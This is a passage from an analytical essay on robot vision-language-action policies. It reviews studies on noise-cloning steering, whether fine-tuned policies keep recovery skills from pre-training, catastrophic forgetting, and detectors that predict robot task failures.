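There is still good reason to take the hypothesis seriously. If small policies behave like Kang and colleagues' networks, an ordinary clone will output roughly the average action on a very unfamiliar input. A noise-cloning policy will instead output the average noise, which the VLA combines with its own image of the scene. If the cup has fallen over, the VLA still receives the image of the fallen cup and can respond to it.

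A policy often seems to work well enough with average noise. Pan and colleagues' flow-matching policy succeeded almost as often with the noise fixed at its average, zero, as with newly sampled noise. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* improves frozen policies by using the same well-chosen noise vector for every observation.

Moderate errors in the noise can also have little effect on the action. In the one-number example, if the steps are very small, a change of 1 in the noise moves the gripper by one standard deviation, which is half a centimetre. If the VLA were more certain, with a standard deviation of half a millimetre, the gripper would move only that far. Wagenmaker and colleagues likewise expect many different noises to lead to the same action when the demonstrators all acted alike.

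This protection depends on the VLA having the last word. *RL²-VLA* (2026) instead mixes the velocities of the VLA and a small steering network at every step of the flow:

$$v = w\, v_{\text{VLA}} + (1-w)\, v_{\text{RL}}$$

The weight $w$ is random and averages 0.5. Suppose both velocities are constant, and the VLA alone would move the gripper 2 centimetres while the small network alone would move it 10. With equal weights, the gripper moves 6 centimetres, so half of the small network's error remains in the action.

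Tang and colleagues also tested how precise the noise has to be. They took actions from the expert policy, recovered the corresponding noises, and added random values before running the flow forwards. Values with a standard deviation of 0.1 made no difference. To their surprise, a standard deviation of 1 or 2 raised the success rate substantially, so the VLA clearly doesn't need exactly the right noise.

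But the expert supplied a new action for every chunk, so it could correct the effects of the previous one. The added errors were also random, whereas a small policy may repeat the same error across similar images. The test shows that the VLA tolerates random errors in otherwise good noise, but it doesn't show whether the VLA tolerates noise that is consistently wrong.

### Why bad noise might do harm after all

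The small policy's output is a learned vector, so it needn't resemble a random draw. In the simulated experiments, Tang and colleagues let each noise value range from −5 to 5 so that the small policy could reproduce actions that were unusual for the VLA. In a standard normal distribution, a value beyond ±5 occurs about once in 1.7 million draws. A small policy that outputs several values near 5 and repeats them over ten steps gives the VLA noise it practically never received in training.

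Wagenmaker and colleagues describe this risk somewhat inconsistently. In their main text, they write that standard training makes a diffusion policy map any noise to an in-distribution action. In an appendix, they warn that its behaviour on unlikely noise "may be unreliable", and they recommend limiting each noise value to a range, with bounds from ±1 to ±3, when the robot learns by practice. The appendix is more convincing, because the network is trained only on the noise that is sampled.

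A small policy's errors may also be particularly harmful. Noise cloning teaches it to vary the noise in the directions that change the action, so its errors may well lie in those directions too. Random noise, by contrast, spreads over all directions, including many that hardly affect the action. No experiment has tested this directly.

Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) present some evidence in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* that steering can do real damage. They developed a rival method, Contrastive Direction Steering, which leaves the noise unchanged and adds a learned push at every step of the flow. They also ran their own version of Tang and colleagues' live steering, but not the noise-cloning policy. The table gives success rates in percent, with a partial success counted as half in the real-arm scores.

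| Gökmen and colleagues' tests | Frozen policy alone | Flow Reversal Steering | Contrastive Direction Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 62 hard LIBERO tasks | 5.3 | 7.2 | 20.6 |
| π0.5, objects in new positions | 26.6 | 31.6 | 45.6 |
| π0.5, reworded instructions | 96.4 | 91.5 | 84.1 |
| π0, reworded instructions | 88.1 | 49.5 | 71.6 |
| π0.5, real robot arm | 32 | 45 | 79 |

The tests with reworded instructions give the best evidence on whether a frozen policy catches steering errors, because rewording doesn't change the task and the frozen policies already did it well. Flow Reversal Steering cut π0's success rate from 88.1% to 49.5%, even though it steered towards the correct object. A frozen policy that could turn almost any noise into a suitable action should have lost much less. π0.5 lost only about five points, so tolerance to steering seems to vary a lot between VLAs. Gökmen and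 colleagues' version of Flow Reversal Steering may also have been worse than the original.

Gökmen and colleagues' version gained 1.9 points on the 62 hard tasks, compared with 6.6 in Tang and colleagues' experiment. Gökmen and colleagues took steering directions from the simulator's exact object positions and used a fixed rule for when to steer, while Tang and colleagues let a vision-language model decide both the direction and the timing. The real-arm results come from 41 to 47 trials per method, and the person scoring the trials knew which method was running.

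### Falling back on the wrong object

Gökmen and colleagues say noise has little effect on π0.5 because the policy is nearly deterministic. In one simulated scene, the frozen policy was told to pick up the butter at the front but picked up another object with all 32 noise draws. With Flow Reversal Steering, it still picked up another object in 30 of 32 cases. For 205 recorded moments when the policy was failing, they estimated the chance that random noise would bring the gripper within 2 centimetres of its target by the end of the action chunk. The median estimate was about $10^{-22}$.

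They also calculated that a change of 1 in the noise moves the action by only about 0.001 per dimension on average. This may understate the effect on the robot, because 250 of the 320 numbers in each chunk are padding that the robot never executes. But the 32 identical choices suggest that noise has little influence in some scenes.

When noise hardly affects the action, neither the small policy's mistakes nor its good choices matter much. The system falls back on roughly what the VLA would have done alone, which in the butter scene means taking the wrong object. When noise strongly affects the action, steering works better, but bad noise is also more dangerous. Tang and colleagues chose real tasks in scenes that allowed many reasonable behaviours, which may be why cloned noise worked so well there.

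On the towel task, the frozen VLA succeeded 5% of the time by itself, which is a rough guide to how well the robot would do with only the VLA to fall back on. If the small policy became useless halfway through, the VLA would be unlikely to finish the task, although it might do better than 5% with the towel already in the gripper. A useful fallback therefore has to return the robot to a state where the small policy can steer again. This might happen easily after a missed grasp. If the VLA opens the gripper and reaches for something nearby, the scene may again resemble the small policy's training data, and the small policy can steer the next reach towards the right object.

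A toppled cup is harder to recover from, because the VLA would have to stand it up, or pick it up as it lies, with little useful guidance. The VLA may also have knocked the cup over itself. When Gökmen and colleagues told the unsteered π0.5 to pick up the furthest of several cups, in one trial it went to a nearer cup and knocked it over.

The VLA can also help only if its own training data covered such scenes. Otherwise, the VLA's action may be as unreliable as the small policy's noise.

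Even where the fallback works, broad pre-training may not be the reason. The VLAs in Tang and colleagues' simulated experiments had already been fine-tuned on other LIBERO tasks, with similar objects and the same simulated arm, so their reasonable behaviour could come from that narrower data. The real robot used a version of π0.5 trained further on DROID, a much more varied collection of robot recordings, so broad data is a more plausible explanation there. But Tang and colleagues didn't compare this policy with a frozen one trained only on narrow data.

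## Do fine-tuned policies keep the recoveries learned in pre-training?

Fine-tuned policies keep some of what they learned in pre-training, but the main experiments don't show whether that includes recoveries. Pre-training often helps most when a scene has changed, which is encouraging for the fallback idea. But researchers have mostly measured how often a robot finishes its task, and a policy can finish more often by making fewer mistakes, without getting better at recovering from them. A fine-tuned policy can also lose recoveries it learned in pre-training, unlike the large policy that Tang and colleagues froze.

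### Pre-trained policies against policies trained from scratch

In 2024, Black and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on five new tasks, including stacking bowls, putting a plastic container in a microwave and replacing a paper towel roll, and trained the same architecture from scratch on the same task data. The pre-trained version was often better, sometimes by a factor of two, and its advantage was largest on tasks that resembled the pre-training data. This fits the idea that a fine-tuned policy reuses skills from pre-training, but those skills may be grasps rather than recoveries.

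Each score was an average over only 10 trials. If a policy trained from scratch succeeds 4 times out of 10 and a pre-trained one 8 times, the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.17 on Fisher's exact test). Pre-training also didn't guarantee better results, as two earlier pre-trained policies, OpenVLA and Octo, did worse after fine-tuning than older methods trained only on the new task.

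The Toyota Research Institute ran a much more careful comparison in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers pre-trained a diffusion policy on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each task. They also trained a policy with the same architecture from scratch on each task's demonstrations. The from-scratch policies trained for more steps on these demonstrations than the fine-tuned ones (100,000 against 30,000 for real-world tasks), so too little task-specific training is unlikely to explain their performance.

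They ran 50 real trials or 200 simulated ones for each combination of task, policy and condition. In the real trials, the policies were interleaved in random order, and the operator didn't know which one was controlling the robot. The operator used an image of the intended scene, laid over the live camera view, to put the objects back in the same places for each policy. The study included 1,800 real trials and over 47,000 simulated ones. However, a measured success rate of 50% in 50 trials has a 95% interval of about 36% to 64%, so the real-robot tests could miss moderate differences.

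Barreiros and colleagues then repeated many of the tests under changed conditions. In simulation, they changed the lighting, backgrounds, textures and cameras. On the real robots, they used unfamiliar objects and extra clutter, or moved the task to a robot station that did not appear in the fine-tuning data. The table shows the number of tasks on which the fine-tuned policy did significantly better than the one trained from scratch.

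| Barreiros and colleagues' tests | Normal conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks that were also in pre-training | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Real tasks that were also in pre-training | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| New short simulated tasks | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New long simulated tasks, full success | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| New long simulated tasks, share of steps completed | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
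| New long real tasks, full success | 2 of 5 | – |
| New long real tasks, share of steps completed | 4 of 5 | – |

The second row has five results under changed conditions because two of the three tasks were tested under both kinds of change. The fine-tuned policy did significantly worse on one simulated task in each condition, a different task each time.

The rise from 3 to 10 out of 16 is the study's best evidence that pre-training helps where the task data give little guidance. But the simulated changes mostly affected how the scene looked from the start. A policy that has seen many kitchens may recognise a mug under strange lighting and never make a mistake it has to recover from. The result is therefore at least as strong evidence for more robust perception as for recovery.

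On the long tasks, too, the fine-tuned policies' advantage could come from fewer mistakes or from more recoveries. In one task, the robot had to open a cabinet and set a breakfast tray with nine items. The policy trained from scratch never completed it in 50 trials. A fine-tuned policy did better with 15% of the 229 demonstrations than the from-scratch policy with all of them.

More varied pre-training also helped. Barreiros and colleagues pre-trained policies on a quarter, half, or all of their own tasks, or on all of them plus data from other laboratories' robots. When they fine-tuned each policy on 15% of the demonstrations for the new long tasks, each addition raised the share of steps completed. The variety of pre-training mattered less for policies with plenty of task data. If recoveries are part of pre-training's benefit, they too should matter most for a policy with few demonstrations,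 such as the one trained on 50 upright cups.

For all these results, Barreiros and colleagues trained each policy once, so their statistics account for random variation between trials but not between training runs.

### Did extra time let the robots recover?

Barreiros and colleagues didn't count recoveries, but one of their side results gives a rough clue about them. In simulation, every attempt ended after a fixed time. On the real robots, the operator stopped an attempt only if the robot succeeded, became dangerous, stopped making progress or got stuck in a loop. The robot therefore had time to make a mistake and correct it.

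For two real tasks, putting a kiwi in the centre of a table and turning a mug the right way up, the researchers also calculated what the success rates would have been under the simulator's time limit. The difference between these and the actual success rates shows how many attempts succeeded only after that limit. The table converts the percentages into successes out of 50 attempts.

| Task and policy | Succeeded within the limit | Succeeded later | Late successes as a share of attempts unfinished at the limit |
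|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi, from scratch | 10 | 12 | 30% |
| Kiwi, pre-trained only | 2 | 8 | 17% |
| Kiwi, fine-tuned | 35 | 6 | 40% |
| Mug, from scratch | 23 | 19 | 70% |
| Mug, pre-trained only | 14 | 14 | 39% |
| Mug, fine-tuned | 25 | 19 | 76% |

Barreiros and colleagues write that the extra time helped the pre-trained and fine-tuned policies more, because these tended to do a wrong task before the right one. Their figures don't clearly support this. The extra time gave the from-scratch policies 12 and 19 more successes, and the fine-tuned ones 6 and 19. The fine-tuned policies did slightly better as a share of the attempts still unfinished at the limit, but 6 out of 15, against 12 out of 40 for the from-scratch policies, is far too little data to establish a difference.

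Some late successes were probably slow attempts rather than recoveries. The attempts still unfinished at the limit may also differ in difficulty between policies. The fine-tuned policy had already finished most of the kiwi attempts, so the 15 that remained may have been the hard ones. Still, if fine-tuned policies had kept many recoveries that from-scratch policies lacked, the gap between the two kinds of policy would probably be clearer.

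The policies without fine-tuning had the lowest shares of late successes. They had been trained on the broad data, and no later training had overwritten what they learned, but on these tasks they often did something other than what they were instructed to do. Across all the simulated tasks from pre-training, they did about as well as the from-scratch policies, and on the real robots they sometimes did worse. A fine-tuned policy that reverted completely to its pre-trained behaviour would therefore often be mediocre.

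### A pause that survived fine-tuning

The same study in effect includes an accidental test of the fallback, although Barreiros and colleagues treat it as a data-quality problem. In many of their demonstrations, the robot hardly moves at first because the operator was slow to begin or the control software was still loading. They left these idle moments in the pre-training data but, for the simulated tasks, cut them from the data for fine-tuning and for training from scratch. The cut removed everything before the gripper had moved 5 centimetres or turned 15 degrees.

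The trimmed demonstrations therefore begin after the arm has left its starting position, while every real attempt begins with the arm at rest there. That position is unfamiliar from the fine-tuning data but very familiar from the pre-training data, in which the robot often stays still there.

On three tasks that Barreiros and colleagues examined closely, the fine-tuned policies took much longer to start moving than policies trained from scratch on the same trimmed demonstrations. On one of these tasks, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy never left its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts and succeeded 33.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the policy trained from scratch. When the researchers also trimmed the pre-training data, the fine-tuned policies started quickly.

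This looks a lot like the pre-trained fallback, except that the policy fell back on doing nothing rather than on a recovery. In a situation that the fine-tuning data had left out, it did what the pre-training data showed, even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Changing only the pre-training data removed the behaviour, a control that most anecdotes about recovery lack.

These pauses are weak evidence that recoveries survive fine-tuning just as well. The pre-training data included the cup task, so the policy was repeating behaviour from the same task rather than borrowing it from another. Staying still is also much simpler than standing up a fallen cup. And the long pauses on the cup task disappeared when the lighting and cameras changed. Perhaps the policy reverts to pre-trained behaviour only in scenes that closely match the pre-training data. That would make it less likely to use pre-trained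 recoveries, because accidents rarely look exactly alike.

Entrants in a competition based on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, reported that their policy retried failed actions, although they said no demonstration contained a retry. The retries may have come from pre-training, but the entrants did not train a comparison policy without it. They also did not count the recoveries, and the policy scored only 1.78%.

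A policy can also retry without having learned any recoveries. After a missed grasp, the object is often still in place with the gripper above it, so the scene looks much as it did just before the attempt. An ordinary cloned policy may reach for the object again because that is what its demonstrations show in that situation. Retries after an object has fallen over or rolled away would be stronger evidence of a learned recovery, since the old movement would no longer work.

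### Small changes that defeat a fine-tuned policy

Moving an object a few centimetres often disrupts fine-tuned policies, which suggests that they can't readily draw on their broad pre-training. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on a single demonstration of each of ten long tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. They then froze the fine-tuned policy and used reinforcement learning to train a small network to edit its actions. The success rate on these tasks was 0% before fine-tuning, 33.5% after it, and 91.2% with the trained network editing the policy's actions.

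Pre-training contributed to this. A policy trained on the same single demonstration, but with generic image features and no robot pre-training, succeeded at least once on only three of the ten tasks.

Kowshik and colleagues then changed the scenes. They took most of the changes from LIBERO-PRO, a set of altered LIBERO tasks that other researchers built to expose memorised solutions, but designed the object displacements themselves. Each table cell gives the success rate in percent before and after the change, on the tasks where that change made sense. For displaced objects, the "before" figure is the average of the paper's results for the same three tasks.

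| Change to the scene | Tasks | One demonstration | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | 10 | 33.5 → 34.7 | 91.2 → 90.2 |
| New colours, textures or sizes | 5 | 38.9 → 31.3 | 88.7 → 82.0 |
| Same kind of object, different shape | 4 | 25.8 → 6.3 | 92.5 → 29.0 |
| Two objects swap places | 5 | 38.9 → 0 | 88.7 → 0 |
| Objects displaced by up to 5 cm | 3 | 13.3 → 10.4 | 85.8 → 63.6 |
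| Objects displaced by up to 10 cm | 3 | 13.3 → 6.4 | 85.8 → 35.6 |
| Objects displaced by up to 20 cm | 3 | 13.3 → 2.2 | 85.8 → 14.2 |

Both policies performed well with new wording and colours, which Kowshik and colleagues attribute to the underlying large model, but they performed badly when the robot had to move differently. Swapping two objects reduced both policies' scores to zero on all five tasks, even though every object was still familiar and within reach.

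The policies may not have forgotten anything here. The original π0.5 couldn't do these tasks either, so a policy that fell back on it completely would also have scored 0%. Falling back on it should still let the robot reach for a mug wherever the mug is, but a success rate for the whole task can't show whether the robot did that and then failed at something else.

The displacements are closer to what happens after a mistake, since a failed grasp can easily push an object 5 centimetres. Moving the objects that far reduced the practised policy's successes by about a quarter, and moving them up to 20 centimetres reduced its successes by five-sixths. The one-demonstration policy's successes fell at a similar rate, but it had so few to begin with that most came from one task. Fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations gave success rates of 79.3%, 63.3% and 24.7% at the three distances, so more task data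 helped a great deal where broad pre-training hadn't been enough.

The tests don't measure recovery, because all of these changes were in place before the attempt began and the arm started in its usual posture, with nothing knocked over or half done. Recovering from a real mistake would probably be harder than handling these changes, because the arm would also be in an unusual position.

Kowshik and colleagues informally observed that the one-demonstration policy usually approached the right objects in the right order, but its contact, alignment, grasping and recovery were unreliable. On a real two-armed robot that sorted blocks into containers, practice raised success from 40% to 67% over 15 trials, and the robot began to make corrections that the researchers hadn't seen before. If π0.5 had brought suitable corrections from pre-training, some of them should have appeared before the practice.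 This is the most direct evidence in these studies against the fallback, but it rests on watching a small number of attempts.

They also examined one critical moment in a simulated task, drawing 33 actions from the one-demonstration policy and 33 from the practised one. The practised policy's actions succeeded, and even the nearest of them was 4.5 units from any action the one-demonstration policy produced. When they sampled the one-demonstration policy again, its new actions fell within about 0.01 units of the earlier ones. The successful action was therefore effectively absent from that policy, and better sampling would not have found it. They didn't check whether π0.5 would have produced the action before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may have removed it, or π0.5 may never have been able to produce it.

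### What does training on robot data erase?

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training on new data erases what a network learned from old data. In a robot policy, robot training can erase what the vision-language model learned from the internet, and fine-tuning on one task can then erase what the policy learned from other robot data. Recoveries are mainly at risk in the second step, but the first can also harm them, because a policy needs to recognise a fallen cup before it can pick a suitable movement.

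A second study from the Toyota Research Institute, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026), found clear signs of the first kind. The researchers trained 89 vision-language-action policies, using about 4,000 hours of robot and human recordings and 50 million image-text examples, and tested them in 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real ones. Co-training means training on the robot's own demonstrations together with other kinds of data. Effective co-training preserved the underlying model's visual and language knowledge, which deteriorated when the researchers trained only on robot data.

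Kowshik and colleagues' results suggest that brief fine-tuning does less damage. The small network that edited π0.5's actions took the large model's internal features as input. On two of three tasks, it learned about equally well with features from the original π0.5, the version fine-tuned on one demonstration, or one fine-tuned on 50. So the fine-tuning apparently left the useful features intact.

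The fine-tuning method may partly explain why the results differ. Kowshik and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. Lin and colleagues' baseline also trained on far more robot data, 523 hours covering 403 tasks. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different things. A policy can keep excellent features and still choose the wrong movement, as the test with swapped objects showed.

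### Three remedies for forgetting

The most obvious remedy is to keep some of the old data in the training mix. Lin and colleagues tested this by training first on only the additional data, then on the target robot's demonstrations, with or without the additional data.

Continuing to train on images and text in the second phase improved performance on unseen tasks and made the robot better at following instructions, especially with unfamiliar objects. Demonstrations from other kinds of robot helped in the first phase, but keeping them in the second added little. That is somewhat discouraging for the fallback, because the recoveries would be in the robot demonstrations, not in the images and text. However, Lin and colleagues measured success and task completion, not recovery, so the policy could have kept rare corrections without changing those scores much.

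None of the additional data made a significant difference on familiar tasks in familiar conditions. The gains came when scenes were altered or when tasks or instructions were new, much as in the earlier Toyota study. A policy trained on all the useful kinds of data succeeded in 72.6% of simulated trials on unseen tasks, which Lin and colleagues report as a 36.4% improvement over robot data alone.

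They then fine-tuned this policy on three long tasks, such as pouring ingredients into soup, with 200 demonstrations each. It completed an average of 90.2% of the steps over 30 trials per task, again well ahead of a fine-tuned policy pre-trained only on robot data and of one trained from scratch. They report that the weaker policies often failed to align a cap with a bottle, position a spatula for grasping or pick up a transparent glass, while the best policy did all of this precisely. So this advantage, the only one Lin and colleagues explain, came from making fewer mistakes.

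Their second phase still covered 403 tasks, so it differed greatly from fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations of one task. The tiny policy from earlier shows how the old data could matter in the narrower case. Fine-tuning on upright cups changed its weights from 2 and 11 to 5 and 11. For a toppled cup, with features $(0.6, 0.8)$, the fine-tuned policy moved the gripper 11.8 centimetres instead of the correct 10.

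If engineers add the old examples of toppled cups to the fine-tuning data, training also changes the second weight. The policy ends up with weights of 5 and 8.75, since $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 8.75 = 10$, and both movements are right. This works only if the engineers still have the old data and those data include toppled cups.

Engineers who have the old weights but not the old data can try to merge the two policies by averaging their weights:

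$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pre-trained}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the tiny policy gets weights of 3.5 and 11. It moves 10.9 centimetres for the toppled cup, which halves the error, but only 3.5 centimetres for the upright cup, where the new task requires 5. In a policy this simple, merging always improves one skill at the expense of the other, because averaging the weights is the same as averaging the actions. A network with billions of weights may have room for both skills, so merging could work better, but averaging doesn't guarantee that.

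Ai and colleagues use a third remedy, known as knowledge insulation, in π0.7. A smaller action network produces the robot's movements using the internal features of a large vision-language model, often called the backbone, but the action network's training errors don't change the backbone's weights. The backbone still learns about robots because it also trains to predict actions in a compressed form called FAST tokens, which it handles much like words.

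Insulation should help a policy keep recognising a toppled cup, but it doesn't by itself preserve the right response, because the action network still changes during fine-tuning. The tiny policy's movement for the toppled cup went wrong even though its features never changed.

The action tokens may not help every model either. Lin and colleagues added FAST tokens to their training and found no overall benefit, and performance on unseen tasks got worse. The tokens did better when they came from a larger, more varied collection of robot data, so they may be useful at a larger scale than Lin and colleagues could test. These experiments varied the tokens but not the protection of the backbone, so they provide little evidence about insulation as a whole.

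### What if there is no fine-tuning?

Ai and colleagues avoided the second kind of forgetting by not fine-tuning π0.7 for individual tasks. With one set of weights, the model made espresso, folded laundry and built cardboard boxes about as well as specialist models that Physical Intelligence had trained for each job with reinforcement learning. On box building and the harder laundry task, it completed more successful attempts per hour than the specialists. The training data included all of these tasks, so the results show that one model can retain many practised skills, but they don't show that it can improvise new ones.

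π0.7's training data is also better suited to teaching recovery than clean demonstrations. It includes failures, low-quality attempts and recordings of a person stepping in while a policy controlled the robot. Like the labels in DAgger, these interventions can show the right action in states that a policy reached through its own errors. This makes π0.7 a more favourable case for the fallback than π0, but it also makes the role of breadth harder to isolate, because the policy may have learned a correction from another task or from a person fixing the same mistake in the same task.

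To find out how much the robots' own attempts contributed, Ai and colleagues trained a version of π0.7 without any recordings from the evaluation of earlier models. It did worse on all four tasks they tested. A version that kept those recordings but lacked the labels for speed, quality and mistakes also did worse. Both differences were largest in successes per hour.

Fewer recoveries could explain part of the loss, since the missing recordings show many states that human demonstrators rarely reach. But the recordings also include fast, skilful attempts by the specialist models, so removing them left π0.7 with fewer good examples to copy. If recoveries were the main benefit, removing the recordings should have lowered the success rate sharply, because a recovery often turns a failing attempt into a successful one. Successes per hour fell more, which suggests that much of the benefit was speed,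 although quicker corrections would also save time. Ai and colleagues report success rates, speed and progress through each task, but not how often π0.7 made a mistake and then corrected it.

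## What else can bring a robot back when its training does not?

Besides relying on pre-training, engineers can use a detector to stop the robot or call a person, steer the robot back towards states from its demonstrations, or train it specifically to recover. Each approach has worked in some experiments, but engineers must prepare it for the kind of trouble the robot will meet. Detectors still miss many failures, especially on tasks outside their training data.

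### Measuring how unfamiliar a scene is

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, built a detector for fine-tuned VLAs that needs no recordings of failures. It combines two signals, and the first is a distance. Just before a VLA outputs an action chunk, its last layers hold a list of numbers, called features, for each action in the chunk. The researchers pass the fine-tuning data through the policy once and record the mean $\mu_s$ and covariance $\Sigma_s$ of the features at each position $s$ in the chunk. When the robot runs, the current features $f_s$ get the score

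$$\max_s \; (f_s-\mu_s)^\top \Sigma_s^{-1} (f_s-\mu_s)$$

The score is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to how much the features normally vary. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and a strange image shifts both by 1. The first shift adds 1 to the score and the second adds 100.

In a flow-matching policy, the features also depend on the random noise that the action starts from. Seligmann and colleagues therefore use the same noise every time they compute the score, so it changes only when the observation does.

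The second signal is whether the policy's consecutive predictions agree. If a policy predicts 50 actions and executes 25, the 25 unused actions cover the same moments as the first 25 of the next prediction. In successful attempts the two sets usually agree. The detector divides any disagreement by how far the arm is moving, because a one-centimetre mismatch matters more in a slow, precise movement. It also averages over time, since a single change between predictions is normal.

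The alarm goes off when either signal passes its threshold, which the researchers set using 20 successful attempts. A simple way to set a threshold is to take the highest score from each of $n$ successful attempts, sort these scores from lowest to highest, and use the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of false alarms. With $n = 20$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is the highest of the 20 scores. Another successful attempt under the same conditions then has at most a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding it. However, one odd attempt among the 20 can push the threshold so high that the detector misses most failures.

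The table shows π0.5's results on real robots, in percent. It omits a sixth task because the paper reports identical figures for both policies on that task, which looks like a copying error.

| Task in Seligmann and colleagues' tests | Failures caught by distance | Failures caught by inconsistency | Failures caught by either | False alarms from either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 3 | 82 | 82 | 14 |
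| Drawer | 61 | 50 | 69 | 33 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 89 | 89 | 12 |
| Stack T | 53 | 35 | 66 | 0 |
| Mixer | 24 | 17 | 33 | 0 |

The combined detector caught between a third and nine-tenths of the failures. The false-alarm rates are rough estimates because each task had only about 80 attempts, and 20 of the successful ones were used to set the thresholds.

The inconsistency signal worked well when the robot's movements became jerky. Distance tended to work better when the policy kept repeating a failing action or made default movements that didn't fit the scene. Distance is therefore more useful for detecting the smooth replays that He and colleagues observed, because a policy can replay the wrong demonstration with perfectly consistent action chunks. Seligmann and colleagues note that both signals can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

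### Predicting failure before it happens

A detector trained on failures can learn what precedes them. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small network that takes the internal features of a much larger one as input. They trained this probe, called VLA-TuG, on successful and failed attempts, and a vision-language model marked when each failure began.

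The researchers labelled every step up to that moment as failing and discarded the later steps, so that the probe would learn the warning signs instead of what a scene looks like after the task has failed. A version trained on a short window before the failure and all the steps after it scored about half as high on LIBERO-X, a set of simulated tasks.

Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the failure. Their main score is the share of failures caught, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that sounded the alarm at random at the start of attempts would score about 20%. The table compares the probe with a distance detector, which checks whether the features are closer to those of successful or failed attempts.

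| Podolinsky and colleagues' detectors | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new skills | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 67.8 | 39.0 | 47.6 | 25.8 |
| Distance | 71.2 | 15.9 | 43.0 | 19.6 |

The probe and the distance detector are about equally good on familiar tasks. On new skills, the distance detector does no better than chance, while the probe keeps some of its ability. On a new real-world task, even the probe is only slightly better than chance.

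False alarms also increase on new tasks. On LIBERO-X, with a threshold meant to allow a 20% false alarm rate, the probe had a 19% rate on familiar tasks and caught 73% of failures in time. On new tasks, the false alarm rate rose to 37% and the probe caught 62% of failures in time.

A stricter procedure limits both missed failures and false alarms, and returns no threshold if it can't guarantee both limits. When Podolinsky and colleagues required at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% of failures caught in time, the procedure found a threshold in only 7 of 14 runs. In those runs, the probe caught 58% of failures in time with 10% false alarms on familiar tasks, and 37% with 16% false alarms on new tasks.

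About 90% of the alarms on familiar tasks were correct in those runs, but more than half of the attempts in the dataset were failures. If a more reliable robot failed in 50 of 1,000 attempts, the probe would give 29 timely warnings and 99 false alarms at the same detection and false-alarm rates, so an operator might soon start ignoring the alarms.

### Falling behind schedule

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, predict failure from successful demonstrations alone. They train a linear formula to estimate from π0.5's features what fraction of the task's time remains. If $\hat\zeta_t$ is that estimate at time $t$ and successful demonstrations last $\mu_T$ on average, the robot's lag is

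$$\hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$$

Suppose a task normally takes 20 seconds. After 15 seconds, a quarter of it should remain. If the features indicate that 60% remains, the lag is 0.35. The alarm goes off if the lag exceeds the threshold.

In simulation, with false alarms limited to 5%, this probe had caught no failures a quarter of the way through the episode, 19% by halfway, 54% by three-quarters and 64% by the end. A more complex detector, also trained on failures, had caught 37% by halfway and 72% by the end. On average, the progress probe's alarms came 60% of the way through the episode. Neither Bhardwaj and colleagues nor Podolinsky and colleagues report how many seconds of warning an operator would get, so it is hard to know whether a person could step in before the cup falls.

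The progress probe worked well on new tasks in simulation. It gave a randomly chosen failed attempt a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one 91% of the time when it had trained on all the tasks, and 90% of the time on tasks it hadn't trained on. For a detector that measured how unusual the same features were, the figure fell from 90% to 63%.

The real-robot results are much less stable. On pouring coffee beans, the corresponding figure for single moments was 26%, worse than guessing, when the probe had trained on that task, and 84% when it hadn't. There is no obvious reason why training on the task should lower the figure so much, so the difference probably reflects the small test of 20 attempts per task.

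*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that distance detectors tend to struggle with new tasks. In one simulated test, a Mahalanobis detector's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 51.3%, where 50% is chance. The paper's own detector, trained on failed attempts without labels for when the failure began, fell only from 85.2% to 83.4%. The distance detector lost less accuracy in most of the other tests, and the paper's own detector fell from 85.6% to 71.3% in one. Distance detectors may struggle because everything about a new task is unfamiliar, whether or not the robot is doing it well.

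### Unfamiliar doesn't mean failing

A policy can succeed in a scene far from its training data. In work by He and colleagues, for example, a lookup table flagged all seven altered scenes as unfamiliar, but the diffusion policy still recalled the right demonstration in five.

An alarm that automatically stops the robot could prevent a recovery the policy learned in pre-training. Seligmann and colleagues measure distance from the fine-tuning data. If those data are 50 demonstrations with upright cups, a toppled cup should set off the alarm even if the policy learned to stand one up from its broader pre-training data. A progress probe has a similar problem, because a robot that pauses to stand up a cup falls behind schedule.

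Engineers could give the policy a few seconds to recover before they stop it. Whether that is wise depends on what could go wrong in the meantime. Suppose stopping costs $S$ minutes of a person's time. If the robot continues, it recovers with probability $p$, causes damage that takes $D$ minutes to put right with probability $q$, and otherwise needs the same help as before. Stopping is cheaper on average when

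$$qD > (p+q)S$$

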